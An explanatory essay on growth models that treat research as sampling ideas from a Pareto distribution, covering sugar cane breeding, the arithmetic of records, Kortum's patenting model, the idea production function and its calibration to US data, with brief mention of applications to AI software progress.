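# Ideas as draws from a Pareto distribution: growth models, research productivity and AI software progress

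## Ideas as random draws: the basic concepts

Some models of economic growth treat research as random sampling. Each idea researchers try is a draw from a probability distribution of productivities. Most draws are poor, a few are very good, and the economy uses only the best one found so far. Samuel Kortum developed the best-known version in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) to explain why US productivity had grown at a roughly constant pace over four decades in which research employment rose sixfold. In his model, breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances, because each new draw has to beat a better existing idea. More recently, economists have applied closely related equations to progress in AI software, including the case where AI systems do the research themselves.

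The speed of progress in such a model depends on how many draws researchers make and how common extremely good draws are. The average quality of ideas hardly matters, because only the best draw counts.

### Productivity, growth and research effort

Productivity is how much output a given quantity of inputs yields. If a factory used to make 100 chairs and now makes 110 with the same workers and machines, its productivity has risen by 10 percent. Economists often use total factor productivity, which counts labour and capital together, and treat its level, A, as a measure of technology. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use A for the algorithmic efficiency of AI software, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed, A doubles.

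Technology grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) points out that income per person in the United States has done roughly that for 150 years, growing about 2 percent a year. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so at 2 percent income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold over the whole period. Under linear growth, technology rises by the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage shrinks. For example, an increase of two units is 2 percent of 100 but only 0.2 percent of 1,000.

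Ideas can raise everyone's income because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Economists therefore call ideas "nonrival". A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per person.

Research effort, R, is the input that produces ideas. Economists measure it by counting researchers, or by dividing research spending by researchers' wages so that pay rises do not count as extra research. In the sampling models, R is the number of new draws per year.

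Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise the yield of a crop by 2 percent a year, and a few decades later the same growth takes 4,000 researchers. Research productivity has fallen by three quarters, although yields are still growing by 2 percent a year. Because the measure uses percentage growth, it can fall even when each researcher adds as many bushels per acre as before. That would be the case here if yields had quadrupled in the meantime. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found research productivity falling sharply across the industries, products and firms they examined.

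### Draws, records and the best so far

Suppose researchers are looking for better ways to make a single product, and they learn how productive a method is only by trying it. The first five methods have productivities of 1.2, 3.1, 1.1, 2.4 and 4.0. The manufacturer adopts the first method, switches to the second, ignores the next two and switches again at the fifth. The stock of draws, K, rises from 1 to 5, while the best draw so far, Z, rises from 1.2 to 3.1 and then to 4.0. Bad ideas, like the third and fourth, waste effort but never lower Z, because the manufacturer keeps using the best method found so far.

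On this view, most ideas are bad. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, recounts a seminar where Paul Romer described the immense number of ways to combine existing ingredients, and George Akerlof asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream".

A draw that beats all earlier ones is a record. In Kortum's models, a record is an idea good enough to patent. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) shows that the latest of K independent draws from the same distribution has a 1/K chance of being a record, because each draw is equally likely to be the highest. Adding up these chances gives about 3 records in the first 10 draws, between 7 and 8 in the first 1,000, and about 12 in the first 100,000. These numbers are the same for any continuous distribution, but the size of the improvement each record brings depends on the distribution's shape.

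A single technology therefore improves in jumps, and the waits between jumps get longer. An economy contains many technologies, and averaging over them smooths the jumps into a trend. Z is the best draw in one technology, and A is the level across many.

All this assumes that the distribution stays fixed, so researchers keep searching the same pool however much they have learned. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, objects that real researchers learn to direct their search towards technologies more advanced than anything they would have thought of before. If the distribution shifts upward in step with the best draw, a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. Jones defends the fixed distribution by letting it cover every technology that could ever exist. Smartphones had to come after telephones and semiconductors because these were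 among their ingredients, so the order can be explained without a shift in the distribution. This defence seems reasonable for technology as a whole, but it is weaker for a narrow field, where an advance made elsewhere, such as a better microscope, can change what researchers are likely to find.

### Fat tails and thin tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that describes very large values. In a Pareto distribution whose smallest possible value is 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is

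P(draw exceeds x) = x^(−α)

The tail exponent, α, measures how fast large values become rare. A lower α means a fatter tail. The chance that a draw exceeds 10 is 1 in 1,000 when α = 3 and 1 in 10 when α = 1.

In a Pareto distribution, multiplying a threshold by a given number always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same factor, however high the threshold is. With α = 3, draws above 20 are one-eighth as likely as draws above 10, and draws above 2,000 are one-eighth as likely as draws above 1,000. The sizes of the largest cities and personal fortunes roughly follow this pattern.

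The exponential distribution, by contrast, has a thin tail, meaning one that falls faster than any power of x, and so eventually faster than any Pareto tail, however large its α. (It shares only a name with exponential growth.) If the average draw is 1, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), or about 1 in 22,000 for a draw above 10 and 1 in 485 million for a draw above 20. The normal distribution, or bell curve, also has a thin tail. It describes adult heights fairly well, and although some people are 20 percent taller than average, nobody is three times as tall.

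When the tail is so fat that α is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has an infinite mean. For larger α the mean is α/(α − 1), which is 1.5 at α = 3 and 11 at α = 1.1. At α = 1, draws between 1 and 10 contribute about 2.3 to the mean. Draws between 10 and 100 are about ten times larger and ten times rarer, so they contribute another 2.3, as does every further tenfold range. The average of a sample therefore tends to climb as the sample grows. The median at α = 1 is 2, and it is a safer description of a typical result.

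The table below therefore gives the median of the best of K draws, the value it has an even chance of exceeding. The best draw is below x only if all K draws are, so the median is the x for which all K draws fall below x with probability one half.

| Number of draws, K | Pareto, α = 1 | Pareto, α = 3 | Exponential, mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,443 | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | 144,270 | 52.4 | 11.9 |

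After ten draws, the best draw from an exponential distribution is slightly higher than the best from a Pareto distribution with α = 3, so a short record of research would barely distinguish the two. Each hundredfold increase in draws then multiplies the Pareto best by about 4.6 but adds only about 4.6 to the exponential best. The two numbers are close only because α = 3. Jones shows that the best of K draws grows in proportion to K^(1/α) for a Pareto distribution and to the logarithm of K for an exponential one. If the stock of draws grows by a constant percentage each year, the Pareto best also grows by a constant percentage, equal to the growth rate of K divided by α. The exponential best rises only linearly, which is the basic reason Kortum needed a Pareto tail.

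Even with a Pareto tail, each successive improvement of the same proportion takes more draws. At α = 3, raising the typical best from 2.5 to 11.3 takes 990 further draws, and the next improvement of about the same proportion takes 99,000. Doubling the best always requires eight times as many total draws at α = 3, and twice as many at α = 1.

### The idea production function

Many economists leave out the individual draws and write down directly how research effort turns into better technology. The usual equation, the idea production function, goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

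growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much researchers lose by duplicating each other's work. At λ = 1 there is no loss, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, perhaps because many researchers pursue the same promising lead.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the level of technology, A, rises. If β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research effort can produce. If β = 3, every doubling cuts it to an eighth. If β = 0, the same effort produces the same growth rate at any level of A.

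If the tail is Pareto and each researcher makes a fixed number of draws per year, average technology eventually follows the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = α. The exponent α, which measures how thin the tail is, then also measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. But the equation can also hold for other reasons, so evidence that β is positive does not show that research is sampling from a Pareto distribution.

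The important quantity for long-run growth is the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, A doubles twice, and so quadruples; if r is 0.5, it rises by 41 percent. This interpretation is exact when research effort grows at a steady percentage rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give an equivalent definition of r for steady growth, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the equation, A grows at a constant rate only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year and r is 0.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year.

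Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. "Endogenous" means that the model explains growth through people's decisions to do research, instead of assuming it from outside. Growth is only "semi" endogenous because it lasts only while research effort keeps growing, so its long-run pace still depends on an outside force, usually population growth, which supplies the additional researchers. With a fixed number of researchers and β = 1, technology improves by the same absolute amount every year, so its growth rate falls towards zero.

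In Romer's 1990 model, by contrast, β is zero and a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth forever. It also implies that more researchers produce faster growth. Jones proposed his modified version in 1995 because the record of the industrialised countries did not fit that prediction.

### Notation

The same Greek letters mean different things in different papers. In his 1994 paper, Kortum writes the tail exponent as 1/λ, so his λ is unrelated to duplication. The teaching note uses λ for the rate at which each researcher makes discoveries. Jones uses β for the Pareto exponent in *Recipes and Economic Growth* and for the exponent of the idea production function in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Using β for both makes sense in Kortum's model, where the two exponents are equal, but is confusing elsewhere. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation,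 adds another variant. From here on, the symbols have the meanings given in the table.

| Symbol | Meaning | Other notation |
|---|---|---|
| K | stock of draws: all ideas tried so far | |
| R | research effort | I in Erdil and colleagues; L in Cunningham and colleagues |
| Z | best draw in one technology | |
| A | level of technology; for AI software, algorithmic efficiency | S in *GATE*, for software |
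| α | tail exponent of the Pareto distribution | 1/λ in Kortum; β in Jones; θ in *Innovation as a search process* |
| λ | loss from duplicated research (none at λ = 1) | |
| β | how fast ideas get harder to find | 1 − φ in some of Jones's papers; φ in *GATE* |
| r | returns to research, λ/β | λ/φ in *GATE* |

The letter φ needs the most care because its meaning varies between papers. *GATE* uses φ for β and sets it at 0.32 for software. Reading that figure in Jones's alternative notation, where φ is 1 − β, would give β = 0.68 and, with λ unchanged, cut the calculated returns to research by more than half.

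## 1976 to 1996: research as search, and a puzzle in the data

### Breeding sugar cane

The idea of research as sampling came from agriculture. A sugar cane breeder crosses two plants, grows thousands of genetically different seedlings and keeps the best, which can then be reproduced exactly from cuttings. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, Evenson and Kislev (1976) built a general theory on this example.

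Their evidence came from a breeding station in Barbados. Using seedlings from random crossings, the station released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it started a second programme, which crossed parent plants chosen for particular traits and produced 14 important varieties within a decade. The new programme tested 1,800 seedlings for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine, while the old programme needed 13,000 per success over the same years. Returns fell as breeders kept sampling the same distribution, and recovered when they moved to a better one.

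In the model, researchers make draws each year and adopt the best one if it beats their current yield. Yields follow an exponential distribution that starts from a floor set by basic scientific knowledge. Suppose the average draw is one unit above the floor. If the current yield is g units above the floor, a new draw beats it with probability e^(−g), and the average improvement when it does is one unit, however large g is. The expected gain from a draw is therefore e^(−g), which is 0.135 at g = 2 and 0.007 at g = 5.

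Eventually a draw costs more than its expected gain is worth. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent gain is worth 20 times its annual value, so if a draw costs 0.1 units, this happens once g passes 5.3. Better varieties still exist, because the exponential distribution has no upper limit. A lower interest rate or cheaper experiments would make the search worthwhile again, and so would a larger planted area, because the same discovery would raise more output.

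Evenson and Kislev conclude that without such changes, technology stagnates unless basic research keeps raising the floor. If the floor rises by 0.1 units a year, one draw a year keeps the yield about 2.3 units above it, and five draws a year keep it about 3.9 units above. In both cases yields rise by 0.1 units a year in the long run, so more applied research raises the level of technology but doesn't change how fast it improves. Basic research can also widen the distribution, as the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did by collecting 15,000 rice varieties for breeders to draw on. Evenson and Kislev (2005) later applied the model to the crop varieties of the Green Revolution.

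### Paying for draws out of output

The long-run pace of progress in the sugar cane model comes from outside the model. In *Searching for Investment Opportunities*, Bental and Peled (1991) looked for a source of growth inside the economy, and used a Pareto distribution in their worked example. A firm starts with k units of capital and gives up a fixed amount, c, for each draw. It keeps drawing until it finds a technology good enough to adopt, then puts its remaining capital into production. Output is proportional to the technology's productivity times capital to the power γ, so at γ = 0.5, four times the capital doubles output from the same workforce.

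The firm stops drawing when the expected gain from another draw no longer covers its cost. If the technology in hand has productivity Z, the next draw beats it with probability Z^(−α), and a draw that does so raises the logarithm of output by 1/α on average. Paying for the draw lowers the logarithm of output by about γc/k. Setting the expected gain equal to the cost gives the lowest productivity the firm will accept:

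Z = (k / (αγc))^(1/α)

Richer firms search longer for a better technology, because each draw uses up a smaller share of their capital. At α = 2, a firm with four times as much capital as another sets the minimum productivity it will accept twice as high. Output therefore rises with capital to the power γ + 1/α, where γ is the direct effect of more capital and 1/α is the effect of searching longer.

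If this sum is at least 1, growth can continue indefinitely, because better technology raises output and the extra saving funds the additional draws needed for the next improvement. Firms pay for draws with output, not researchers' time, so growth in income per person does not depend on population growth. But the condition is demanding, since capital's share of income suggests a γ of about 0.3, which would require α to be 1.43 or less. Steady growth also needs the sum to be almost exactly 1, because above 1 expected growth tends to speed up as the economy gets richer.

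In the published version of their model, *The Accumulation of Wealth and the Cyclical Generation of New Technologies* (1996), Bental and Peled found that growth comes in cycles. After a major discovery, firms stop searching and accumulate capital until they are rich enough for research to pay again. In *Quantitative Growth Effects of Subsidies in a Search Theoretic R&D Model* (2002), they fitted the model to Israeli business data for 1975 to 1990. They set γ + 1/α equal to 1 and arrived at an α between 2.3 and 2.4, with γ at about 0.57, nearly twice capital's usual share of income. They had to simulate the 16 years 40,000 times because the tail is so fat that simulated histories differ greatly from one another.

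### How often records occur

These models describe how good the best draw is. The shape of the distribution does not affect how often a new best draw appears, since the K-th draw always has a 1/K chance of being the best so far.

Whether a draw is a record depends only on how it ranks against earlier draws, so stretching or squeezing the productivity scale changes the size of the records but not which draws are records. The distribution has to be continuous so that ties have zero probability.

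The expected number of records after K draws is the sum of the chances for each draw:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.577

The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, the amount by which the sum exceeds the natural logarithm when K is large. For K = 100, the formula gives 4.605 + 0.577, or about 5.2 records. For K = 10,000, it gives 9.210 + 0.577, or about 9.8. So the first 100 draws yield about five records, and the next 9,900 yield fewer than five more.

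Each doubling of the stock of draws adds about 0.69 records on average (the natural logarithm of 2), whether the stock grows from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million. Any doubling has an even chance of bringing no record, because the best of all the draws is as likely to be in the first half as in the second.

### The puzzle of the early 1990s

Around 1990, economists explained growth quite differently, and the leading models were those of Paul Romer (1990), Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman (1991), and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992). In *Growth*, Jones (1998) says these models make the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers. In the idea production function, this means λ = 1 and β = 0. If 100,000 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, 300,000 should produce 6 percent. If a constant share of a growing population works in research, the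 growth rate should keep rising.

The American data showed nothing of the kind. Kortum assembled these series for 1957 to 1989:

| US series | 1957 | 1989 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers in industrial research | 229,400 | 720,200 | 3.6% |
| Successful domestic patent applications | 39,200 | 58,500 | 1.3% |
| Total factor productivity, manufacturing | – | – | 2.0% |
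| Total factor productivity, private business | – | – | 1.3% |

The number of researchers more than tripled, while productivity kept growing at a modest pace. Patents per 100 researchers fell from about 17 to 8. Although the number of patents rose by half, Kortum treats it as fluctuating around a constant level, and the longer record partly supports this. Domestic applications in the United States had shown little trend since the 1920s, and domestic patenting in France, Germany and Britain had shown none since 1952. Japan was the exception. These figures exclude inventions first patented abroad because they come from research done elsewhere. Including them would have added a clear upward trend. US patent counts did climb steeply after 1990.

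One possible explanation is that inventors had started to patent a smaller share of their ideas. Kortum had earlier concluded that this must be part of the explanation, but by 1994 he doubted it because surveys of research managers showed no such decline. He still considered the question open. A shift of research towards industries that patent little cannot be the whole explanation, since patents per unit of research spending fell in every US manufacturing industry with data.

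Jones (1995) examined the productivity side of the puzzle in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. If a model ties the long-run growth rate to a variable that has risen permanently, growth should have risen too, unless something else offset it. Jones fitted a constant-growth trend to US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5 percent too high. Income grew by 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and by 1.75 percent a year afterwards.

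Growth rates vary so much from year to year that these averages are imprecise. Comparing 1880–1929 with 1950–1987, Jones could not rule out that growth had risen by as much as 1.88 percentage points, which would have doubled it. But a tripling would have meant a rise of about 3.6 points, far outside that range. Evidence from other rich countries is harder to interpret, because several grew unusually fast while rebuilding after the Second World War. Since 1950, though, growth had trended down in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The models' prediction therefore fails even with a generous allowance for error, which is why Jones's own equation has a positive β.

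### What record arithmetic explains

If a patent is a record, the patent half of the puzzle follows almost directly from the arithmetic of records. Suppose researchers have made 1,000 draws in some technology, and the stock of draws grows by 3.6 percent a year. Next year they make 36 draws, each with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a record, so the expected number of records is 0.036. Decades later, when the stock has reached 10,000, they make 360 draws a year, each with about a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number is still 0.036, because the additional draws exactly offset the lower chance of success.

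The expected number of records per year in one technology is R/K, where R is the number of new draws that year and K is the stock of past draws. If research effort has grown at a steady rate n for long enough, the stock also grows at rate n, so R/K equals n. Kortum's model has a fixed number of technologies, J, so the whole economy produces a constant J × n patents a year. If n is 3.6 percent, each technology improves about once every 28 years, and it would take between 1.1 and 1.7 million technologies to produce 40,000 to 60,000 patents a year.

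In this model, patenting depends on how fast research grows rather than on how much of it there is. If the number of researchers doubled and then went on growing at the old rate, patents would double at first and gradually return to their previous level. If the number of researchers stopped growing, patents would dwindle, because the same number of new draws each year would be compared with an ever larger stock of past draws. Kortum reports a separate test in which patenting rose with current research and fell with a measure of past research, as the model predicts.

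Alwyn Young and several other economists proposed a different solution in the late 1990s. If the number of products grows with the population, additional researchers spread out over more products, so research per product stays constant, and so does growth. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. It also seems to leave the patent half of the puzzle unsolved, since constant research per product should produce more patents as the number of products grows.

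Record arithmetic does not solve the productivity half of the puzzle, because it does not determine how large the improvements are. With the exponential distribution of the sugar cane model, each record adds one unit on average. If patents arrived at a constant rate, productivity would therefore rise only linearly, and its growth rate would fall towards zero. The growth rate would fall even sooner if draws had an upper limit, because the improvements would shrink as the best draw approached that limit.

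Zvi Griliches, an economist who studied patents and productivity, had run into the same difficulty in 1990. If every patent adds one unit to the stock of knowledge, a constant number of patents makes the stock grow by a smaller percentage each year, yet productivity growth had not declined that way. He noted that the figures would fit if patents were, on average, percentage improvements rather than fixed additions. For manufacturing productivity to grow by 2 percent a year with 0.036 records per technology, a typical record would have to multiply productivity by about 1.7, and later records would have to be as large in percentage terms as earlier ones. Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution keeps the percentage size of records from changing as technology improves.

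## 1997: Kortum's model and why it needs a Pareto distribution

The proof is part of a full model of an economy, with workers, firms, prices and patents. Kortum presented the model in the 1994 working paper and revised it for the 1997 article. In the working paper, one researcher's discovery never improves the ideas that later researchers draw. The 1997 article adds this effect, called a knowledge spillover, but the Pareto result is easier to follow without it.

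### Goods, ideas and patents

In Kortum's model, the economy produces a large, fixed number of goods, using only labour. At any moment, each person chooses between working in production for a wage and doing research. A researcher gets ideas at random times, say one a year on average. Each idea is a way to make a better version of one randomly chosen good, and the quality of that version is the draw.

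In the 1997 article, the draws are the efficiencies of production techniques instead of the qualities of goods. This makes little difference, because a carpenter doubles their productivity by learning either to make the same chair in half the time or to make a chair twice as good in the same time.

A researcher gets a patent if their idea is better than every earlier idea for the same good. Patents never expire, and each one covers every quality between the previous best and the new one, so nobody else can sell a slightly inferior copy. The owner still has to compete with the previous best version, which rivals can sell at cost. If the new version is 25 percent better, the owner can charge 25 percent more than the cost of production, because buyers would get better value from the old version only if the price were higher than that. At that price, profit is a fifth of the owner's sales, and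 it ends when someone finds a better idea for the same good.

In Kortum's model, researchers cannot choose which good to work on. Kortum calls this a strong assumption and makes it to avoid two complications. If researchers could choose, a patent owner might continue researching the same good to keep rivals out, and other researchers might crowd into neglected goods, where records are easier to set. With random assignment, every good receives the same number of draws on average.

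From here on, R and K count the draws for a single good. The arithmetic of records then gives R/K patents per good per year. This rate approaches n if research effort grows at a constant rate n.

### Why the distribution has to be Pareto

Kortum measures the level of technology, A, as the geometric average of the best draws, so the logarithm of A is the average of the logarithms of Z. Each patent raises the quality of its good by some factor, which Kortum calls the inventive step. If a draw of 12 replaces a previous best of 10, the inventive step is 1.2. The growth rate of technology is therefore

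growth rate of A = patents per good per year × average logarithm of the inventive step

Patenting and productivity growth both seemed roughly constant in the American data, so the average inventive step had to be constant too. Kortum therefore looked for a distribution in which the inventive step does not depend on the productivity level already reached.

Let S(x) be the chance that a draw exceeds x, and let the lowest possible draw be 1, so that S(1) = 1. Suppose the best draw so far is x. A new draw earns a patent if it exceeds x, which happens with probability S(x). It earns a patent with an inventive step larger than y if it exceeds x times y, which happens with probability S(xy). Among new patents, the share with an inventive step larger than y is therefore

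S(xy) / S(x)

This share has to be the same for every x. When x = 1 it equals S(y), so it must equal S(y) for all other values of x as well:

S(xy) = S(x) × S(y)

This is a functional equation, in which the unknown is a function instead of a number. It restricts S tightly, as a few values show. If one draw in eight exceeds 2, then S(2) = 1/8. Setting x and y both to 2 gives S(4) = 1/64, and setting them to 4 and 2 gives S(8) = 1/512. Setting both to the square root of 2 makes the square of S(1.414) equal to 1/8, so S(1.414) is about 0.354.

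The same reasoning fixes S at 2 raised to any fraction. These points lie as close together as one likes, and S can never rise as x increases, so they determine the whole curve. Every doubling of x divides S by 8, which means that S(x) = x^(−3). A different starting value for S(2) gives a different exponent but the same form:

S(x) = x^(−α)

This is the Pareto distribution. Kortum's own proof is shorter. It rewrites the equation in terms of the logarithms of x and y, which gives Cauchy's equation. The only solution here is an exponential function of the logarithm of x, which is a power of x.

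With an exponential distribution, improvements of a given percentage become rarer as the best draw so far gets better. If the average draw is 1 and the best so far is 10, 37 percent of new records beat it by more than 10 percent. Once the best reaches 100, only about 1 new record in 22,000 does. With a Pareto distribution and α = 3, the share is 75 percent at both levels.

Kortum requires the whole distribution of inventive steps to stay the same, which is more than constant growth needs. But requiring only that the average logarithm of the step be the same at every level also gives a Pareto distribution. If the average amount by which the logarithms of draws exceed a threshold is the same for all thresholds, the distribution of their logarithms must be exponential, and a variable whose logarithm is exponential is Pareto.

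The condition can also be relaxed so that the distribution is Pareto "at least in the upper tail", as *Production Functions and Technical Change* puts it. Once the best draw is high, the shape of the distribution at low values no longer matters, because draws there never become records. In *Technology and the Global Economy*, Eaton and Kortum (2024) take the limit in which the number of ideas grows without bound and the lowest possible quality shrinks towards zero. Almost every idea is then useless, but the distribution of the best ideas stays the same. The Pareto condition assumes that the stock of draws grows at a steady percentage rate. Later work found that thinner tails can also give steady growth if the stock grows much faster.

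The proof shows what the distribution must look like if the model is right and both trends are steady, but it isn't direct evidence about how ideas are distributed. Kortum took the Pareto form from Bental and Peled, who had used it as an illustration. An older study had fitted a Pareto distribution to the value of patents to their owners, which differs from their value to society. A direct test would need data on how far individual inventions improve on their predecessors.

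### From inventive steps to growth

The logarithm of the inventive step exceeds u when the step itself exceeds e^u, which with a Pareto distribution has probability e^(−αu). The logarithm therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

At α = 3, the logarithm of the inventive step averages one third, so the step's geometric average is 1.40. Its ordinary average is 1.50, because a few very large steps raise it. Half of all patents improve the quality of their good by less than 26 percent, one in eight at least doubles it, and one in a thousand increases it more than tenfold.

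Each good receives n patents a year, and each patent adds 1/α to the logarithm of its quality on average. The growth rate of technology is therefore

growth rate of A = n / α

where n is the growth rate of the stock of draws. If research effort has grown by 4 percent a year for a long time and α = 3, each good improves about once every 25 years, and technology grows by about 1.3 percent a year.

Adding up the records gives the level of technology as well as its growth rate. After K draws, a good has had about ln K + 0.577 records on average, so

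ln A = (ln K + 0.577) / α

and A is a constant times K^(1/α). At α = 3 the constant is 1.21, so A is 12.1 after 1,000 draws per good and 24.2 after 8,000.

The same scaling holds for the whole range of goods. The chance that all K draws for a good fall below x is (1 − x^(−α))^K. When K is large, this is close to e^(−K·x^(−α)), which is a Fréchet distribution. K and x appear in it only together, as K·x^(−α), so at α = 3 an eightfold increase in draws has the same effect as doubling the quality of every good. Some goods are always far ahead of others, but the percentage spread between them stays constant over time.

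Growth is R/K divided by α, and K is proportional to A^α, so growth is proportional to R × A^(−α). This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = α. At α = 3, growth is about 0.59 × R × A^(−3).

The table follows an economy in which researchers have already made 1,000 draws per good and are making 40 more this year. In one case annual draws keep growing by 4 percent a year, and in the other they stay at 40. The exponent α is 3 in both.

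| Year | Draws per year, growing effort | Growth of A, growing effort | Level of A, growing effort | Growth of A, constant effort | Level of A, constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.3% | 1.0 | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 284 | 1.3% | 1.9 | 0.44% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2,020 | 1.3% | 3.7 | 0.27% | 1.7 |
| 200 | 102,000 | 1.3% | 13.7 | 0.15% | 2.1 |

*Levels are relative to year 0.*

When research effort grows, technology doubles every 53 years. After a century, researchers make 50 times as many draws a year, but technology grows at the same rate as at the start, so research productivity has fallen by 98 percent.

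With constant effort, technology never stops improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero because new records become rarer. Each record still improves on the last by as large a percentage as before. The first doubling takes 175 years and the second takes another 1,400.

### Why people keep doing research

So far we have assumed a path for research effort. In the full model, people's choices determine that path, and it is not obvious why anyone would keep choosing research as records get rarer.

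People do both kinds of work only if the two pay equally well on average. If there have been 1,000 past draws per good, a researcher who has one idea a year has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a patent each year. For research to be worthwhile, the average patent must therefore be worth 1,000 years of wages, rising to 2,000 years when there have been 2,000 draws per good.

In the model, the value of a new patent rises at the required rate. Because the number of goods is fixed, a population that grows by 4 percent a year buys 4 percent more of each good every year, and the profit from owning the best version grows at the same rate. Kortum showed that when research effort grows as fast as the population, the value of patents and the difficulty of getting one rise together, so a constant share of the workforce can keep doing research.

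This works only because patents do not become obsolete faster and faster. Whenever the stock of draws doubles, a patented idea has an even chance of still being the best, however large the stock already was. If the stock grows by 3.6 percent a year, about 3.6 percent of the surviving patents from any given year lose their lead each year, and this rate stays constant over time.

Without population growth, the market for each good stops expanding, so the value of a patent, measured in years of wages, stops rising. Each new draw still makes the next record harder to find, so research eventually becomes unprofitable, everyone works in production, and productivity stops growing. The constant-effort case in the table therefore overstates growth in an economy with a constant population, because it assumes that people keep doing research. Growth can continue without more people only if something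 else raises the supply of skilled labour. Kortum's example is a constant population whose skills grow at a steady rate.

The size of the population, unlike its growth rate, affects only the level of technology. In the simpler version of the model in Eaton and Kortum's *Technology, Trade, and Growth* (2001), a country's stock of ideas is proportional to its labour force multiplied by the productivity of its researchers. Without trade, a country with twice as many workers as another has wages 26 percent higher at α = 3, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26, but both countries grow at the same rate. A subsidy that doubled the share of people in research would similarly leave technology 26 percent higher than otherwise, though it would also take workers out of production. Technology would grow faster for a time and then return to its old growth rate.

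In the same version, the share of the workforce in research is n/α divided by the rate at which people discount the future. With n at 4 percent, α = 3 and a discount rate of 10 percent, the share is about 13 percent. A lower α raises the share because successful ideas are then larger improvements. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would choose the same share.

In the 1994 working paper, by contrast, people do somewhat too much research in all of Kortum's numerical examples. In one, the research share is 21 percent, while a planner would choose 18 percent. Patent owners charge more than the cost of production, so production workers earn less than the value of what they make, and too many people choose research instead. Kortum expected that adding spillovers would probably reverse this result, since researchers earn nothing for making later discoveries easier. The 1997 article includes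 spillovers, and with the values Kortum chose for the model's four parameters, research brings society a return of more than 20 percent a year. With a return that high, too little research seems more likely than too much.

### Fitting the model to the United States

In the working paper, Kortum also tests whether the model can account for the amount of research that Americans did. He sets n at 3.6 percent to match the growth rate of industrial research employment. If research is the source of all productivity growth, α equals n divided by the growth rate of productivity. This gives an α of 1.8 for manufacturing and 2.8 for private business as a whole.

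Kortum then compares the model's research share with research spending as a share of all employees' pay, which was 3.3 percent in 1989. (Scientists and engineers in industrial research were only 0.6 percent of employment, but they earned more than the average worker, and research budgets cover more than their salaries.) The model's prediction is far too high, at 14 percent even with a discount rate of 11 percent. A discount rate that high discourages research because the rewards come later.

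A second way to set α uses statistical studies of how productivity responds to the stock of past research. In the model, a 1 percent increase in the stock raises productivity by 1/α percent. The studies mostly found a response of 0.1 percent or less, which means that α is 10 or more. The model then gets the amount of research about right:

| Basis for α | α | Discount rate | Predicted research share | Yearly growth from research |
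|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of private business productivity | 2.8 | 7% | 21% | 1.3% |
| Growth of private business productivity | 2.8 | 11% | 14% | 1.3% |
| Statistical studies, high estimate | 10 | 11% | 4.0% | 0.36% |
| Statistical studies, low estimate | 20 | 7% | 3.2% | 0.18% |

With these higher values of α, however, industrial research accounts for only about 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth. Kortum represents the rest as a steady fall in production costs that comes from outside the model and is unrelated to research.

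Doubling the level of technology takes about 7 times as many draws in total when α = 2.8, and about a million times as many when α = 20. Ideas would therefore be much easier to find in a model where research accounted for nearly all technological progress than in one where it accounted for little.

Kortum suggests another explanation for the low research share, which he calls more speculative. In the model, inventors lose their profits only when someone has a better idea, but in reality competitors also copy them. Patent renewals offer some support. In Germany, where owners had to pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force, more than 10 percent of the remaining patents lapsed in almost every year from the fifth onwards, and the rates in France and Britain were similarly high. The model predicts a rate of 3.6 percent. If inventors lose their profits that quickly, they will do less research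 than the model predicts, even when their ideas are very valuable to society. A value of α near 2.8 could then be right after all, and research could be responsible for most growth.

Supply chains add to the uncertainty. In Kortum's model, producers use only labour, but real producers also buy materials and components from each other, so a better way to make steel also lowers the cost of cars. Eaton and Kortum show in their 2024 review that real wages then grow at n/α divided by labour's share of production costs. If labour's share is one half and the rest goes on inputs from other firms, a given idea raises wages twice as much in the long run. α would then have to be twice as high to match the same wage growth.

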